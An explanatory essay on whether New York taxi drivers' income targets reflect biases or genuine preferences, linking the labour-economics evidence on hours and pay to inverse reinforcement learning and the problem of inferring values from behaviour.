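# Telling biases from genuine preferences when learning values from behaviour: the case of taxi drivers' income targets

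## A driver who stops at a target: the question and its terms

Income targeting means working until the day's earnings reach a set amount, then stopping. For example, a taxi driver with a target of $240 would work 12 hours on a slow day, when the cab brings in $20 an hour, and 6 hours on a good day, when it brings in $40 an hour. The driver would earn $480 for 18 hours of work. Working 9 hours on each day would bring in $180 on the slow day and $360 on the good day, or $540 in all. The target therefore costs the driver $60 without providing any extra free time.

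Labour economists have argued about drivers like this one since Camerer, Babcock and colleagues published *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers* (1997). AI researchers now face the same puzzle when they try to build systems that learn what a person values by watching what that person does. Such a system has to decide which regularities in behaviour express values and which are mistakes, and stopping at $240 could be either.

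### Three readings of the same two days

Perhaps the target is a rule of thumb that loses the driver money. $240 is easy to remember and easy to check against the day's takings, and a driver could follow the rule for years without doing the sum above. On this reading, the driver wants more money for less effort and would be glad to hear about the missing $60. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, quote the labour economist Henry Farber calling income targeting "clearly nonoptimal from a neoclassical perspective". In the neoclassical model, the standard one in economics, drivers trade income against effort and targets don't matter.

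Alternatively, the driver may really dislike falling short of the target. A day that ends at $180 feels bad, and the $360 day does not make up for it. The driver then gives up $60 to avoid that feeling, much as people pay for insurance. Blow and Crawford hold that caring about gains and losses relative to a target is "not inherently irrational", because a person can rank changes as consistently as levels. They concede that this works only if the driver judges each day on its own, and that such day-by-day accounting makes no sense over a lifetime.

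The driver may also have ordinary preferences, and the observer may have missed something about the job. Suppose the good day was good because of a trade fair that emptied out after six hours, so that a seventh hour would have paid $15. Suppose also that the driver spent most of the slow day parked in the airport queue, which is not very tiring. Six hours and twelve hours are then both sensible, and the matching totals are a coincidence. If the totals matched every week, coincidence would no longer be a plausible explanation. Farber's *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* mentions that with very high discount and interest rates, a driver's need for cash today could be strong enough to produce target earning, even if the driver attached no special value to reaching a target. A driver who owes $240 tonight and can borrow only from a loan shark might be in this position.

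The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give a simpler example of how missing a fact can mislead an observer. A person travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also list other things an observer can get wrong, including the person's available actions and long-term plans. For a taxi driver, these might be a six o'clock deadline for returning the cab to the garage, or a second job.

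The choice of reading matters once somebody acts on it, for example by building an app that plans the driver's shifts. If the target is a bad habit, the app should persuade the driver to work 9 hours every day, and the driver would be grateful. If the driver hates falling short, the same advice causes a miserable shortfall on slow days, which the driver had been avoiding by working longer. If the trade fair is over, the app keeps a tired driver working after the passengers have gone home.

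Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Observation to Intervention* that AI systems which adapt to their users increasingly treat a user's behaviour as the truth about the user's preferences. This is harmless when the aim is only to predict or imitate, since a perfect copy of the driver would also stop at $240 and nobody would need to know why. It becomes a problem when the aim is to do better than the person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the result then depends mostly on the model of the person's mistakes, because that model determines which parts of the behaviour the system should keep and which it should discard.

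### The economists' terms

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. A simple utility for a taxi driver is the day's income minus the effort of earning it, measured in dollars. Suppose the effort of working H hours in a day is equivalent to losing (5/3)H² dollars, so that each hour is harder than the last. Another hour is worth working as long as it pays more than the effort it adds. At $20 an hour, the driver should therefore stop after 6 hours, and at $40 an hour, after 12. Three ways of dividing the same 18 hours between the two days compare as follows.

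| Hours on the $20 day | Hours on the $40 day | Earnings | Cost of effort | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | $480 | $300 | 180 |
| 9 | 9 | $540 | $270 | 270 |
| 6 | 12 | $600 | $300 | 300 |

With this utility, the best plan is to work longer on days when hourly earnings are high and stop earlier when they are low, the reverse of what the target driver does. Working the same hours every day earns more than stopping at a target, but less than the best plan.

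The wage elasticity of hours is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by one percent. The driver with the $240 target works 240 divided by the hourly rate. If the rate rises from $20 to $20.20, the shift shrinks from 12 hours to about 11.88, which is one percent less, so the elasticity is −1. The driver in the bottom row of the table, who doubles hours when pay doubles, has an elasticity of +1. *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (Crawford and Meng, 2011) explains that the neoclassical model predicts a positive elasticity unless income effects are large. An income effect is the tendency of people to take more time off when they are richer, and it should be small here because one day of higher pay barely changes a driver's lifetime wealth.

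To describe a driver who cares about the target itself, economists add a reference point, the level against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Here it is $240. Loss aversion means giving a dollar more weight below the reference point than above it, and economists write the ratio of the two weights as λ (lambda). With I for the day's income and T for the target, the value of the day relative to the target is

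v(I) = I − T when I is at or above T

v(I) = λ(I − T) when I is below T

This is a line with two slopes and a kink at T. Crawford and Meng use a fuller version, with a target for hours as well as income and with ordinary utility added, but only the kink matters here. Under the plan of 9 hours on each day, the slow day ends $60 short, which counts as −60λ, and the good day ends $120 over, which counts as +120. If λ is 2, the two cancel, and the driver is no better off than with two days at exactly $240. If λ is 3, the total is −60, and the driver prefers the target plan although it earns $60 less.

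The kink also explains why such a driver stops where he does. Suppose λ is 3 again and this driver tires faster than the one in the table, so that he values avoiding another hour's work at $45 after six hours and $55 after twelve. On the slow day, an hour below the target is worth 3 × $20 = $60, so he keeps driving until he reaches the target at twelve hours. Another hour would then be worth only $20, so he goes home. On the good day, an hour is worth $120 before the target and $40 after it, so he goes home at six hours. He needs strong loss aversion to stop at the same target on both days. With λ at 2, an hour below the target on the slow day would be worth only $40, and he would go home well short of $240.

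O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, warn that they use "preferences" for whatever predicts a person's behaviour, which may differ from how that person would wish to behave. A driver can therefore have what economists call "reference-dependent preferences" without endorsing the target. Likewise, an economist can fit a λ of 3 to a driver without taking a view on whether the driver would be better off without it.

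### Terms for learning values from behaviour

Computer scientists start their description of the same driver with a Markov decision process, a model of a decision that someone faces repeatedly as circumstances change. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a payoff for each step, usually with a discount on later payoffs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. After each trip, the taxi driver's state might be the hours worked so far, the money earned so far, the time and the place. The two possible actions are to look for another passenger and to stop for the day. The probabilities cover how soon the next passenger turns up and what the fare will be.

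A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The invented driver's policy is to keep driving until earnings reach $240 and then stop. When a policy is partly random, the stopping probability is the chance that the driver ends the shift after a given trip.

A reward function describes numerically what an agent values in each situation, and it has the same role as utility in economics. One driver's reward function might be each fare minus the effort of the trip. If the driver is loss-averse, it would also subtract λ − 1 dollars at the end of the shift for every dollar short of the target.

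Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and all of their biases. This definition separates the three readings. A driver with a bad habit has the plain reward function, fares minus effort, and a planner that stops at $240 regardless. A driver who hates falling short has the reward function with the extra charge, and a planner that maximises it without error. Both produce the same policy. In the case of the trade fair, the reward function is plain and the planner is faultless, and the error is in the probabilities the observer wrote down.

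Real drivers do not follow any rule to the dollar, so most planners in use allow for some randomness. The usual choice is Boltzmann-rational: better actions get exponentially higher probability, so that errors are random and costly ones rare. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The formula is

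π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of that action, including everything likely to follow from it, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The number β sets how reliably the driver chooses the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely after each trip, and as β grows the driver comes closer to always choosing the best one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about training AI systems on human judgements, calls β the rationality parameter and notes that the standard approach treats it as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

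For a taxi driver, the formula depends on the continuation value, which is the driver's expected gain from carrying on working, net of effort. Suppose β is 0.2 per dollar. If carrying on is worth $5 more than stopping, the driver still stops about 27 percent of the time. If it is worth $20 more, that falls to about 2 percent. After six hours of the $40-an-hour day in the table, six more hours would bring in $240 for effort worth $180, a gain of $60, and the chance of stopping is about one in 160,000. An observer who uses this planner and sees the driver go home at $240 on every good day has to conclude either that the driver is far more careless than β = 0.2 allows, or that the driver wants something other than money and rest.

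The randomness in these models can also be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the same formula through economics and computer science in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields' methods. In the economists' version, the driver always takes the best action, and his choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects it, such as a sore back. An early machine-learning method used the formula to model errors in choosing. Going home early could therefore be the best choice for a driver with a sore back in one model and a mistake in the other, and the two models can fit the data about equally well.

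In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer starts with the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a record of what the person did, assumes a planner, and infers the reward function. For a taxi driver, the record would be a log of trips and stops, and the result would be an estimate of what the driver cares about. If the observer's model doesn't allow for the process that actually produced the behaviour, the model is misspecified, and the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when it predicts behaviour well. For example, an observer who rules out income targets may conclude that the driver finds busy days exhausting.

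The last term is identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind, with stated assumptions, would single out one explanation. Suppose every day paid $20 an hour. A driver with a $240 target and a driver with a 12-hour limit would then behave identically, and more records of such days would not tell them apart. A single day at $40 an hour would, since one driver would stop after 6 hours and the other after 12. But if the driver with the bad habit and the driver who hates falling short both stop at $240 whatever the day pays, no number of $40-an-hour days would tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general, because without assumptions about the planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

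### Why taxi drivers

Most employees' hours reveal little about how they would trade income against effort, because their employer sets those hours. Camerer and colleagues chose to study New York cab drivers because they largely decide for themselves how long to work each day, and their earnings change from one day to the next. A permanent raise makes workers richer for good, so they might reasonably choose more leisure. A single busy day adds almost nothing to a driver's long-term wealth, so the neoclassical model clearly predicts that drivers will work longer when hourly earnings are high.

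Drivers also leave unusually detailed records. The 1997 study used daily observations of hours and earnings. Farber's later *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* drew on every New York City taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. A researcher can use trip records to reconstruct how much drivers had earned and how long they had worked when they stopped, which is most of the state in the Markov decision process above. The records don't show how tired the drivers were, what they expected to earn in the next hour, or whether somebody was waiting at home.

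## Estimating how hours respond to pay

Economists first tested for income targets with two numbers per shift, the hours a driver worked and the money he took. Dividing the money by the hours gives his average hourly earnings, which economists in this debate call his wage. They then fit a straight line through many shifts:

log(hours) = a + b × log(hourly earnings) + controls

In logarithms, equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so the slope b is the wage elasticity of hours.

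The controls matter because hours and pay can vary together for reasons unrelated to drivers' choices. In the New York records that Farber analysed in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, day shifts lasted 9.48 hours on average and brought in $26.39 an hour, while night shifts lasted 8.78 hours and brought in $30.13. Without a control for shift, these averages give an elasticity of about −0.6, even though most drivers stick to either days or nights.

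### What each theory predicts

A neoclassical driver should have a positive b if good hours tend to be followed by more good hours. Crawford and Meng point out that if high takings early in the day are pure luck, b should be close to zero, because the driver is slightly richer but has learned nothing about the next hour. A clearly negative b doesn't fit either case.

For a driver who goes home at $240 regardless of pay, b is −1. The loss-averse driver stops at his target only on some days. The driver from the previous section, with λ at 3, values avoiding another hour's work at $45 after six hours and $55 after twelve. If this value rises steadily with the hours, he stops at $240 whenever the day pays between about $19 and $44 an hour. At $15 an hour, he goes home after six hours with $90, even though each dollar below the target counts triple. At $50 an hour, he works past the target and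 stops after nine hours with $450. Outside the middle range, his hours rise with his pay.

Farber derives the same three ranges in general form. In his model, the highest hourly pay at which the driver stops at the target, divided by the lowest, equals

λ^(1/(1 + ν))

where 1/ν is the elasticity the driver would have with no target. If λ is 2 and that underlying elasticity is 0.5, the top of the range is only 26 percent above the bottom. A positive b therefore counts heavily against a strict $240 rule, but less heavily against loss aversion, since a driver whose pay swings widely may spend much of his time outside the range.

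### Trip sheets and division bias

Camerer and colleagues ran the regression on trip sheets, the forms on which New York drivers used to record every fare by hand. Farber describes their three samples as follows.

| Sample | Dates | Shifts | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | 24 April to 14 May 1994 | 70 | 13 |
| TLC1 | 29 October to 5 November 1990 | 1,044 | 484 |
| TLC2 | 1 to 3 November 1988 | 712 | 712 |

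A driver's hours were counted from the first pick-up to the last drop-off, and the regression controlled for weather, weekends and day or night shifts. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, gave elasticities between −0.618 and −0.186. Taken at face value, these mean that drivers work about 2 to 6 percent fewer hours on a day that pays 10 percent more per hour.

Camerer and colleagues knew that these figures might be too low, because hours appear on both sides of the equation. Suppose a driver works 8 hours and takes $200 on each of two days. On the first day he writes down the wrong starting time, so that the sheet shows 7 hours and his hourly earnings come out at $28.57. On the second day the sheet shows 9 hours, and his hourly earnings come out at $22.22. The slope between the two points is

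log(9/7) ÷ log(22.22/28.57) = −1

He has no target and didn't change his hours. But his recorded hours multiplied by his recorded hourly earnings equal $200 on both days, as they would for a driver who always stops at $200. Economists call this division bias. A program that inferred the driver's reward function from these two sheets would face the same problem.

In a real sample, some of the variation in hourly earnings is genuine and some comes from errors in the hours. Let V be the variance of true log hourly earnings and E the variance of the error in log hours. If the errors are unrelated to true pay and hours, and the takings are correct, least squares gives

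estimated slope = (bV − E) ÷ (V + E)

If the true elasticity is 0.5, the estimate is zero when E is half of V and −0.25 when E equals V. As E grows, the estimate approaches −1 whatever the true elasticity is.

Farber mentions several possible sources of error in the trip sheets: mistakes by the drivers, mistakes in copying the sheets, and breaks that nobody recorded as breaks. The sheets also left out tips. That omission alone would not create a slope of −1, because random gaps in the takings add noise to the measure of pay but not to the hours, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

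### Other drivers' earnings as an instrument

To avoid division bias, Camerer and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that moves with a driver's pay but is unrelated to the mistakes on his sheet. They used the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of other drivers' hourly earnings on the same date. If most other drivers did well on a Tuesday, it was probably a good day for this driver too, regardless of what he wrote on his sheet.

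Suppose every driver works 8 hours regardless of pay, which is $20 an hour on Monday and $25 on Tuesday. On both days, half the sheets show 7 hours and half show 9. Least squares on the individual sheets gives an elasticity of −0.56. Comparing Monday's drivers as a group with Tuesday's gives the correct elasticity of zero, because average log hours are the same on both days.

If division bias alone explained the negative estimates, the instrument should have raised them to zero or above. In the small TRIP sample the estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant, but in the two larger samples they fell to between −1.313 and −0.926. The estimates from the larger samples are close to −1, and Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers set a separate income target for each day. A large income effect is an unlikely alternative explanation when only one day's pay changes.

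The samples are small when counted in days instead of shifts. Other drivers' earnings on a given date are nearly the same for everyone who worked that day, so the 1988 estimate is little more than a comparison of three dates. Each driver also appears only once in that sample, so none was observed on both a good day and a bad one. The 1990 sample covers eight dates, including Halloween.

Instruments of this kind don't solve the problem of days like Halloween, when drivers with small children may want to be home by six. With fewer cabs on the street, the remaining drivers find passengers faster and earn more per hour. The economist then sees high hourly earnings and short hours, and the instrument also shows that earnings were high for everybody. The instrument is valid only if a day that is good for other drivers affects a driver's hours solely through his own pay.

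Farber found that fewer cabs were on the street in the rain, although drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather. They therefore can't have been reaching their targets early and going home, which was the best-known example of target earning and the supposed reason passengers can't find a taxi in the rain. Farber compared rainy and dry hours in the records for 2009 to 2013, holding the time of day, the day of the week and the season fixed. In the rain, there were 7.1 percent fewer cabs on the street. Cabs spent 4.8 percent more time with a passenger but covered 2.4 percent fewer miles with one because traffic was slower, and the two effects on hourly earnings cancelled. Farber suggests that drivers stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

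Camerer and colleagues controlled for weather, so rain is not a flaw in their estimates. But other citywide conditions could, like rain, change drivers' hours without changing their pay, and researchers can control only for those they think of. Setting pay at random avoids this problem, which is why a trial with street-paper sellers could later serve as a check on this kind of regression.

Farber also objected to treating a day as having a single wage. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* he attributed the difference between his findings and the 1997 ones partly to "problems with the conception and measurement" of Camerer and colleagues' daily wage. A driver deciding whether to go home at four o'clock cares about what he can earn between four and five. His average since the morning matters only if it helps him predict that, and economists disagree about how well it does. Saia (2021), in *Trouble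 Underground*, notes that Camerer and colleagues found hourly earnings within a day moving together, while Farber's 2005 study found no significant link between one hour and the next. The day's average is also unknown until the driver stops, so it is partly a result of the decision the regression is meant to explain.

### Five years of electronic records

By 2009, meters in New York cabs were reporting every trip electronically, which largely eliminated the handwriting problem. Farber's records held about 180 million trips a year. For most of his analysis he used a random two-fifteenths of the drivers, which gave him 8,802 drivers and 5,047,343 shifts. The records list trips without marking shifts, so he treated any gap of more than six hours between trips as the break between two shifts.

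His least-squares estimate, with controls for the calendar and for differences between drivers, was −0.10. That is much closer to zero than the estimates from trip sheets, as one would expect if errors in the hours had made those estimates too negative. It may also be close to zero because hourly earnings depend partly on luck. One driver may earn more per hour than another on the same day by happening to pick up an airport passenger, and by Crawford and Meng's reasoning, such luck should barely affect when a driver stops.

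As an instrument, Farber used the average hourly earnings on the same day of a second, non-overlapping random group of drivers. The elasticity rose to 0.23 with no controls, 0.57 with calendar controls and 0.59 when he also allowed for fixed differences between drivers. An elasticity of 0.59 means drivers extend a nine-hour shift by about half an hour when pay is 10 percent higher.

The estimated elasticity was 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. Day drivers who lease their cabs have to hand them over in the afternoon, whereas night drivers can decide when to stop based on how the evening is going. Farber points out that if drivers had income targets, this freedom should have made the elasticity lower for night shifts than for day shifts, not higher, because night drivers are better able to keep working on a bad night until they reach the target.

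Farber also looked for target earning on days when pay was close to normal, where it should be easiest to find according to the theory. Suppose a driver's target is what he would earn on an ordinary day, his λ is 1.5 and his underlying elasticity is 0.5. Farber's formulas then imply that he stops at the target whenever pay is between roughly 6 percent below normal and 8 percent above it. (The working paper prints a wider range, about 15 percent below to 12 percent above, which doesn't follow from its formulas at these values.) Average pay across the city fell inside the narrower range on around nine days in ten, so under these assumptions most of the data should show an elasticity near −1. Farber estimated an elasticity of 0.38 on the half of days when pay was closest to normal, within about 2 percent, and 0.58 on the other half.

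The lower figure for ordinary days is weak evidence of targets, as Farber says. But he measured how unusual a day was by average pay across drivers, and one driver's pay varies more than the average does. Some drivers will have had a very good or very bad day when the city as a whole had a normal one, and a positive response from them is compatible with a target.

An average of 0.59 could also hide a minority of target earners. Farber therefore ran a separate regression for each of the 1,267 drivers with at least 750 day shifts and the 1,205 with at least 750 night shifts. In the 2014 working paper, about 25 percent of the day drivers and 11 percent of the night drivers had negative elasticities. *Rethinking Reference Dependence* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2025) gives the share in the published article as just under a third of drivers. Most of the day drivers' negative elasticities were much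 closer to zero than to −1, with only 2.1 percent of day drivers below −0.25 and 0.12 percent below −0.5. Farber adds that chance errors in the individual estimates spread them out and so exaggerate the number below zero. The published abstract of *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* describes the elasticities as "rarely substantially negative" and as growing with drivers' experience.

So almost no driver in these records behaves like the hypothetical one with a strict $240 rule. Weaker targets are harder to rule out, because a driver can work longer when pay is high and still be less willing to continue once he has reached a target.

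Saia looked for this pattern by matching taxi trips from the first half of 2013 to subway breakdowns, which he dated from the transit authority's announcements on Twitter. Drivers did not plan for the breakdowns, which raised what they could expect to earn next by sending stranded commuters out to look for taxis. During breakdowns, drivers were about 15 percent less likely to end their shifts. This response was about 40 percent smaller once they had reached the income Saia took as their target, a difference that a single elasticity of hours would not have shown. But drivers who have passed their usual income also tend to be further into their shifts, so the drop is evidence of a target only to the extent that the drivers being compared are equally tired.

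### Removing rest breaks

Better records alone don't explain Farber's positive result, because Camerer and colleagues' method gives a negative result on the electronic data. Buchholz, Shum and Xu applied the 1997 instruments and controls to the 2012 trip records and obtained an elasticity of −0.680. With Farber's instrument and his more detailed controls, they obtained 0.516.

They think rest breaks cause much of the problem with the first number. Drivers in the 2012 records spent more time between passengers the longer they had been out. By the end of a typical eight- or nine-hour shift, a driver's average hourly earnings had fallen by about $2 compared with other drivers, after adjusting for time and place. Long shifts therefore tend to have low hourly earnings, because tired drivers stop to eat or rest.

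Suppose two drivers on the same day both earn $30 for every hour they actually work. One goes home after six hours with $180. The other stays out for ten hours, rests for one of them and earns $270, or $27 an hour over the whole shift. The second driver has the longer shift and the lower wage, and the slope of log hours against log wage is almost −5. If the economist subtracts the hour of rest, both drivers earned $30 an hour and the negative slope disappears.

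Buchholz and colleagues call this distortion "technology bias" and try three ways of removing it. The first two subtract any waiting time beyond a limit of 30 or 10 minutes. The third replaces each actual wait between trips with the average wait for that driver, place, hour and day of the week.

| Hours counted | Camerer and colleagues' method | Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | −0.680 | 0.516 |
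| Without waiting beyond 30 minutes | −0.365 | 0.970 |
| Without waiting beyond 10 minutes | 0.047 | 1.507 |
| Trips plus average waits | 0.416 | 1.872 |

The sign of the estimate made with the 1997 method depends on what counts as work. Camerer and colleagues had mentioned that excluding breaks of more than 30 minutes made little difference, and the estimate does stay negative when those breaks are excluded. It reaches zero only when breaks of more than 10 minutes are excluded.

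However, breaks don't explain why the two methods disagree. Removing the breaks raises both estimates but widens the gap between them, from 1.20 when the whole shift counts to 1.46 in the bottom row.

The disagreement probably has more to do with the instruments and controls. Buchholz and colleagues argue that an instrument can't remove the bias, because drivers who stay out longer on a busy day also rest more. But this alone wouldn't make the elasticity negative. If drivers stay out longer on a busy day, the extra rest makes their recorded hourly pay rise by less than their true hourly pay. Dividing the increase in hours by that smaller rise makes the elasticity too large, but still positive. A negative estimate requires days on which drivers stay out longer for some reason other than pay. They all rest more on such days, so the other drivers' hourly earnings, which serve as the instrument,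 fall along with each driver's own. Farber's controls for the day of the week and the week of the year absorb many such regular differences, which may be why his method gives a positive elasticity even with the breaks left in.

The correction can also go too far. The city sets taxi fares, so a slow day pays badly largely because drivers spend more of it looking for passengers, which is work. Suppose a driver always works nine hours, so his true elasticity is zero. On a slow day he takes $180 and spends one of the nine hours waiting beyond the 10-minute limit. On a busy day he takes $225 and never waits that long. After the correction, the slow day counts as eight hours and the busy day as nine, so he appears to work more when pay is better. An economist would estimate an elasticity of 0.5 if she calculated hourly pay from the original hours, and 1.1 if she used the corrected hours.

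Substituting average waits for actual ones goes further. A driver who waits 12 minutes for each passenger on a slow Tuesday gets the same waiting time per trip in the data as on a busy one, so making fewer trips looks like working fewer hours. This is a reason to distrust the estimate of 1.872. Buchholz and colleagues' own model of when drivers stop, which contains no targets, puts the elasticity between 0.64 and 0.93.

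They have evidence that the extra waiting late in a shift is mostly rest. If tired drivers were getting worse at finding passengers, they should travel further between one drop-off and the next pick-up. That distance hardly changes until about the ninth hour and grows only slightly after that. But a driver in a long airport queue doesn't travel further either, and the city's records would show the same gap between fares whether he was queueing or resting.

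## Modelling the choice to stop after each trip

After each trip, a driver chooses whether to look for another passenger or go home. Farber modelled this choice instead of daily totals in his 2005 study, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, because he objected to treating a day as having a single wage.

When pay changes within a day, the daily regression can produce an elasticity even if a driver's hours don't depend on pay. Suppose a driver has no target and goes home after either seven or nine hours, at random. If he earns $25 an hour for the first seven hours and $35 an hour after that, his nine-hour shifts average $27.22 an hour, and the regression gives an elasticity of about 3. If the late hours pay $15 instead, it gives about −2.7.

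In *Online Appendix to Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) found signs of this in New York's 2013 trip records. Hourly earnings rise at weekends and fall on weekdays between 10 pm and 1:30 am, when about half of night drivers stop. The elasticity for night shifts, estimated with other drivers' earnings as the instrument, was 1.28 at weekends and 0.28 on weekdays for the same set of drivers.

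### The stopping equation

Farber's model gives the probability that a driver ends the shift after a particular trip. In its simplest form it is

Pr(stop) = a × hours so far + c × income so far + controls + driver effect

The controls include the time of day, the day of the week, the weather and the place where the trip ended. They are proxies for what the driver is likely to earn in the next hour and what else he or she could do with that time. The driver effect allows for some drivers tending to stop sooner than others. Farber fitted the equation as a probit, which transforms the right-hand side so that the probability stays between 0 and 1. In Markov decision process terms, he estimated the policy directly, without first choosing a reward function or a planner. Hours and income enter the equation separately, which avoids division bias.

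In the neoclassical model, c, the coefficient on the money the driver has already earned that day, should be zero. He carries on if the next fare is worth more to him than the effort of earning it. He keeps his earlier earnings whether he stops or not, so they don't affect this comparison. They could matter only through an income effect, by changing how much he values another dollar, and that effect should be tiny for a single day.

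With a target, c should be positive. For example, the loss-averse driver from earlier, with λ at 3 and a target of $240, might have earned $230 eight hours into one shift and $250 eight hours into another. The next trip would bring in $10 and take 20 minutes of work that he would pay about $16 to avoid. On the first shift the $10 counts as $30, so carrying on is worth $14 more than stopping. On the second it counts as $10, so carrying on is worth $6 less. If he looks one trip ahead and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β at 0.2, he stops 6 percent of the time on the first shift and 77 percent on the second. A driver with the same dislike of effort but no target would stop 77 percent of the time on both.

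A target that was only a habit would make c positive too.

### Farber's estimate and its margin of error

Farber collected 584 trip sheets, covering June 2000 to May 2001, from 21 drivers who leased their cabs by the week and could choose their hours each day. With the full set of controls, $100 more income raised the probability of stopping at 8.5 hours by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The abstract of *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* describes income as "weakly related, at best" to stopping and the results as inconsistent with target earning.

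Crawford and Meng re-estimated the equation on 8,958 of Farber's trips. With only hours and income in the equation, an extra $100 of income raised the probability of stopping by 3.5 percentage points, which was significant at the 10 percent level. Adding controls for drivers, time, weather and location reduced this effect to 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4, and it was no longer significant. The controls also reduced the effect of an extra hour from 2.0 points to 0.9, but it remained clearly different from zero.

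Farber's failure to detect an effect does not show that there is none. The 95 percent confidence interval around his estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with his data, runs from about −1.8 to 4.0 percentage points per $100. If drivers went home as soon as they reached a target, the effect would be far larger than 4.0 points, because $100 would take many of them from well below the target to well above it. A weaker influence of targets would fit easily within the interval.

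Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, express the same result in percentages. In Farber's data, 10 percent more income (about $16) went with a 1.2 percent increase in the chance of stopping, from a baseline of 14.67 percent. The confidence interval runs from a 2.0 percent decrease to a 4.4 percent increase. Their own estimate, from far more trips, is a 3 percent increase, which falls within that interval. If 3 percent is the true figure, a study with Farber's standard error would fail to detect the effect slightly more than half the time. His data are therefore evidence against strict targets, but they are too imprecise to show whether income matters at all.

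### How hours can pass for income

More data would shrink the standard error but wouldn't correct an equation with the wrong form. The simple version adds the same amount to the probability of stopping for every hour worked, whereas real drivers become much more likely to stop late in a shift. In the 2013 records, the probability rose from 2 percent about five hours into a shift to 28 percent about five and a half hours later. Because income builds up along with hours, an equation with the wrong curve for hours can attribute part of their effect to income.

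The false effect can go either way. Suppose drivers decide by hours alone, with the probabilities in the second column below.

| Hours so far | True chance of stopping | Income if pay slows late | Income if pay picks up late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | $180 | $180 |
| 8 | 10% | $250 | $230 |
| 10 | 30% | $300 | $300 |

If hourly pay falls late in the shift, a linear model of hours and income fits these numbers perfectly, with each hour adding 25 percentage points to the chance of stopping and each dollar subtracting 0.6 points. If hourly pay rises late in the shift, a linear model again fits perfectly, but each hour subtracts 11 points and each dollar adds 0.6. An economist would conclude that earning more makes drivers less likely to stop in the first case and more likely to stop in the second, although it has no effect in either case. In real data, drivers who have worked equally long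 have earned different amounts, which reduces the false effect but doesn't remove it.

Sorting hours into categories helps only if the categories are narrow. Among drivers who have worked between eight and nine hours, those close to nine have usually earned more and are also more likely to stop, so some of the effect of hours still looks like an effect of income.

Thakral and Tô measured the problem by taking more than 3 million real trips by 1,000 drivers and replacing the drivers' decisions with invented rules. Under the first rule, every driver stops after 9.5 hours and has a 5 percent chance of stopping after any earlier trip, regardless of income. A linear model estimated that 20 percent more income lowered the probability of stopping at 8.5 hours by 0.009. A model with the categories Farber used in 2015 estimated that it raised the probability by 0.038, a large error when the true probability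 is 0.05 at any income. Both false effects were highly statistically significant.

Using ten-minute categories for hours solved the problem under this rule, but not when each simulated driver had his own limit, set one hour below his real average shift. A driver effect raises or lowers a driver's chance of stopping by the same amount all day, so it can't represent a chance that jumps at seven hours for one driver and at nine for another.

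Thakral and Tô solve this by running a separate regression for each point in the shift. To study stopping at 8.5 hours, they use only trips that end within ten minutes of that point, so hours hardly vary and their effect can't be mistaken for an effect of income. The regression allows each driver a separate tendency to stop at that point, and rain or location can matter more late in a shift than early on. Thakral and Tô repeated both simulations 1,000 times, and a test at the 5 percent level found a false income effect in about 5 percent of the runs, as it should. The method needs a lot of data, since the estimate at 8.5 hours alone uses 2.3 million trips.

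### Four versions on the same records

Thakral and Tô then applied this method and three older versions of the equation to the real decisions in the 2013 records. The table shows the percentage change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours when income so far is 1 percent higher. Each row adds a set of controls to those in the rows above. "Categories" means ten bands for hours and ten for income, and "paired categories" means a separate effect for every combination of the two.

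| Controls | Separate regression at 8.5 hours | Straight lines | Categories | Paired categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | −0.00 | 0.69 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| + drivers | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| + time | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| + location | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| + weather | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The estimate in the first column rises when the economist stops comparing different drivers. Drivers who earn more per hour also tend to work longer, so in a comparison across drivers, those with high incomes appear less likely to stop. Adding the time controls raises the estimate again because drivers also work longer on days when they expect good pay.

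Location has the opposite effect. A long fare to Queens or Brooklyn adds a lot to the day's income and may also leave the driver near his home or the garage, where he would be inclined to stop anyway. Controlling for the neighbourhood where the trip ended cuts the estimate from 0.83 to 0.31. Using the same neighbourhood controls for everyone might not account for drivers living in different places, but when Thakral and Tô gave each driver his own location effects, the estimate rose slightly, to 0.36.

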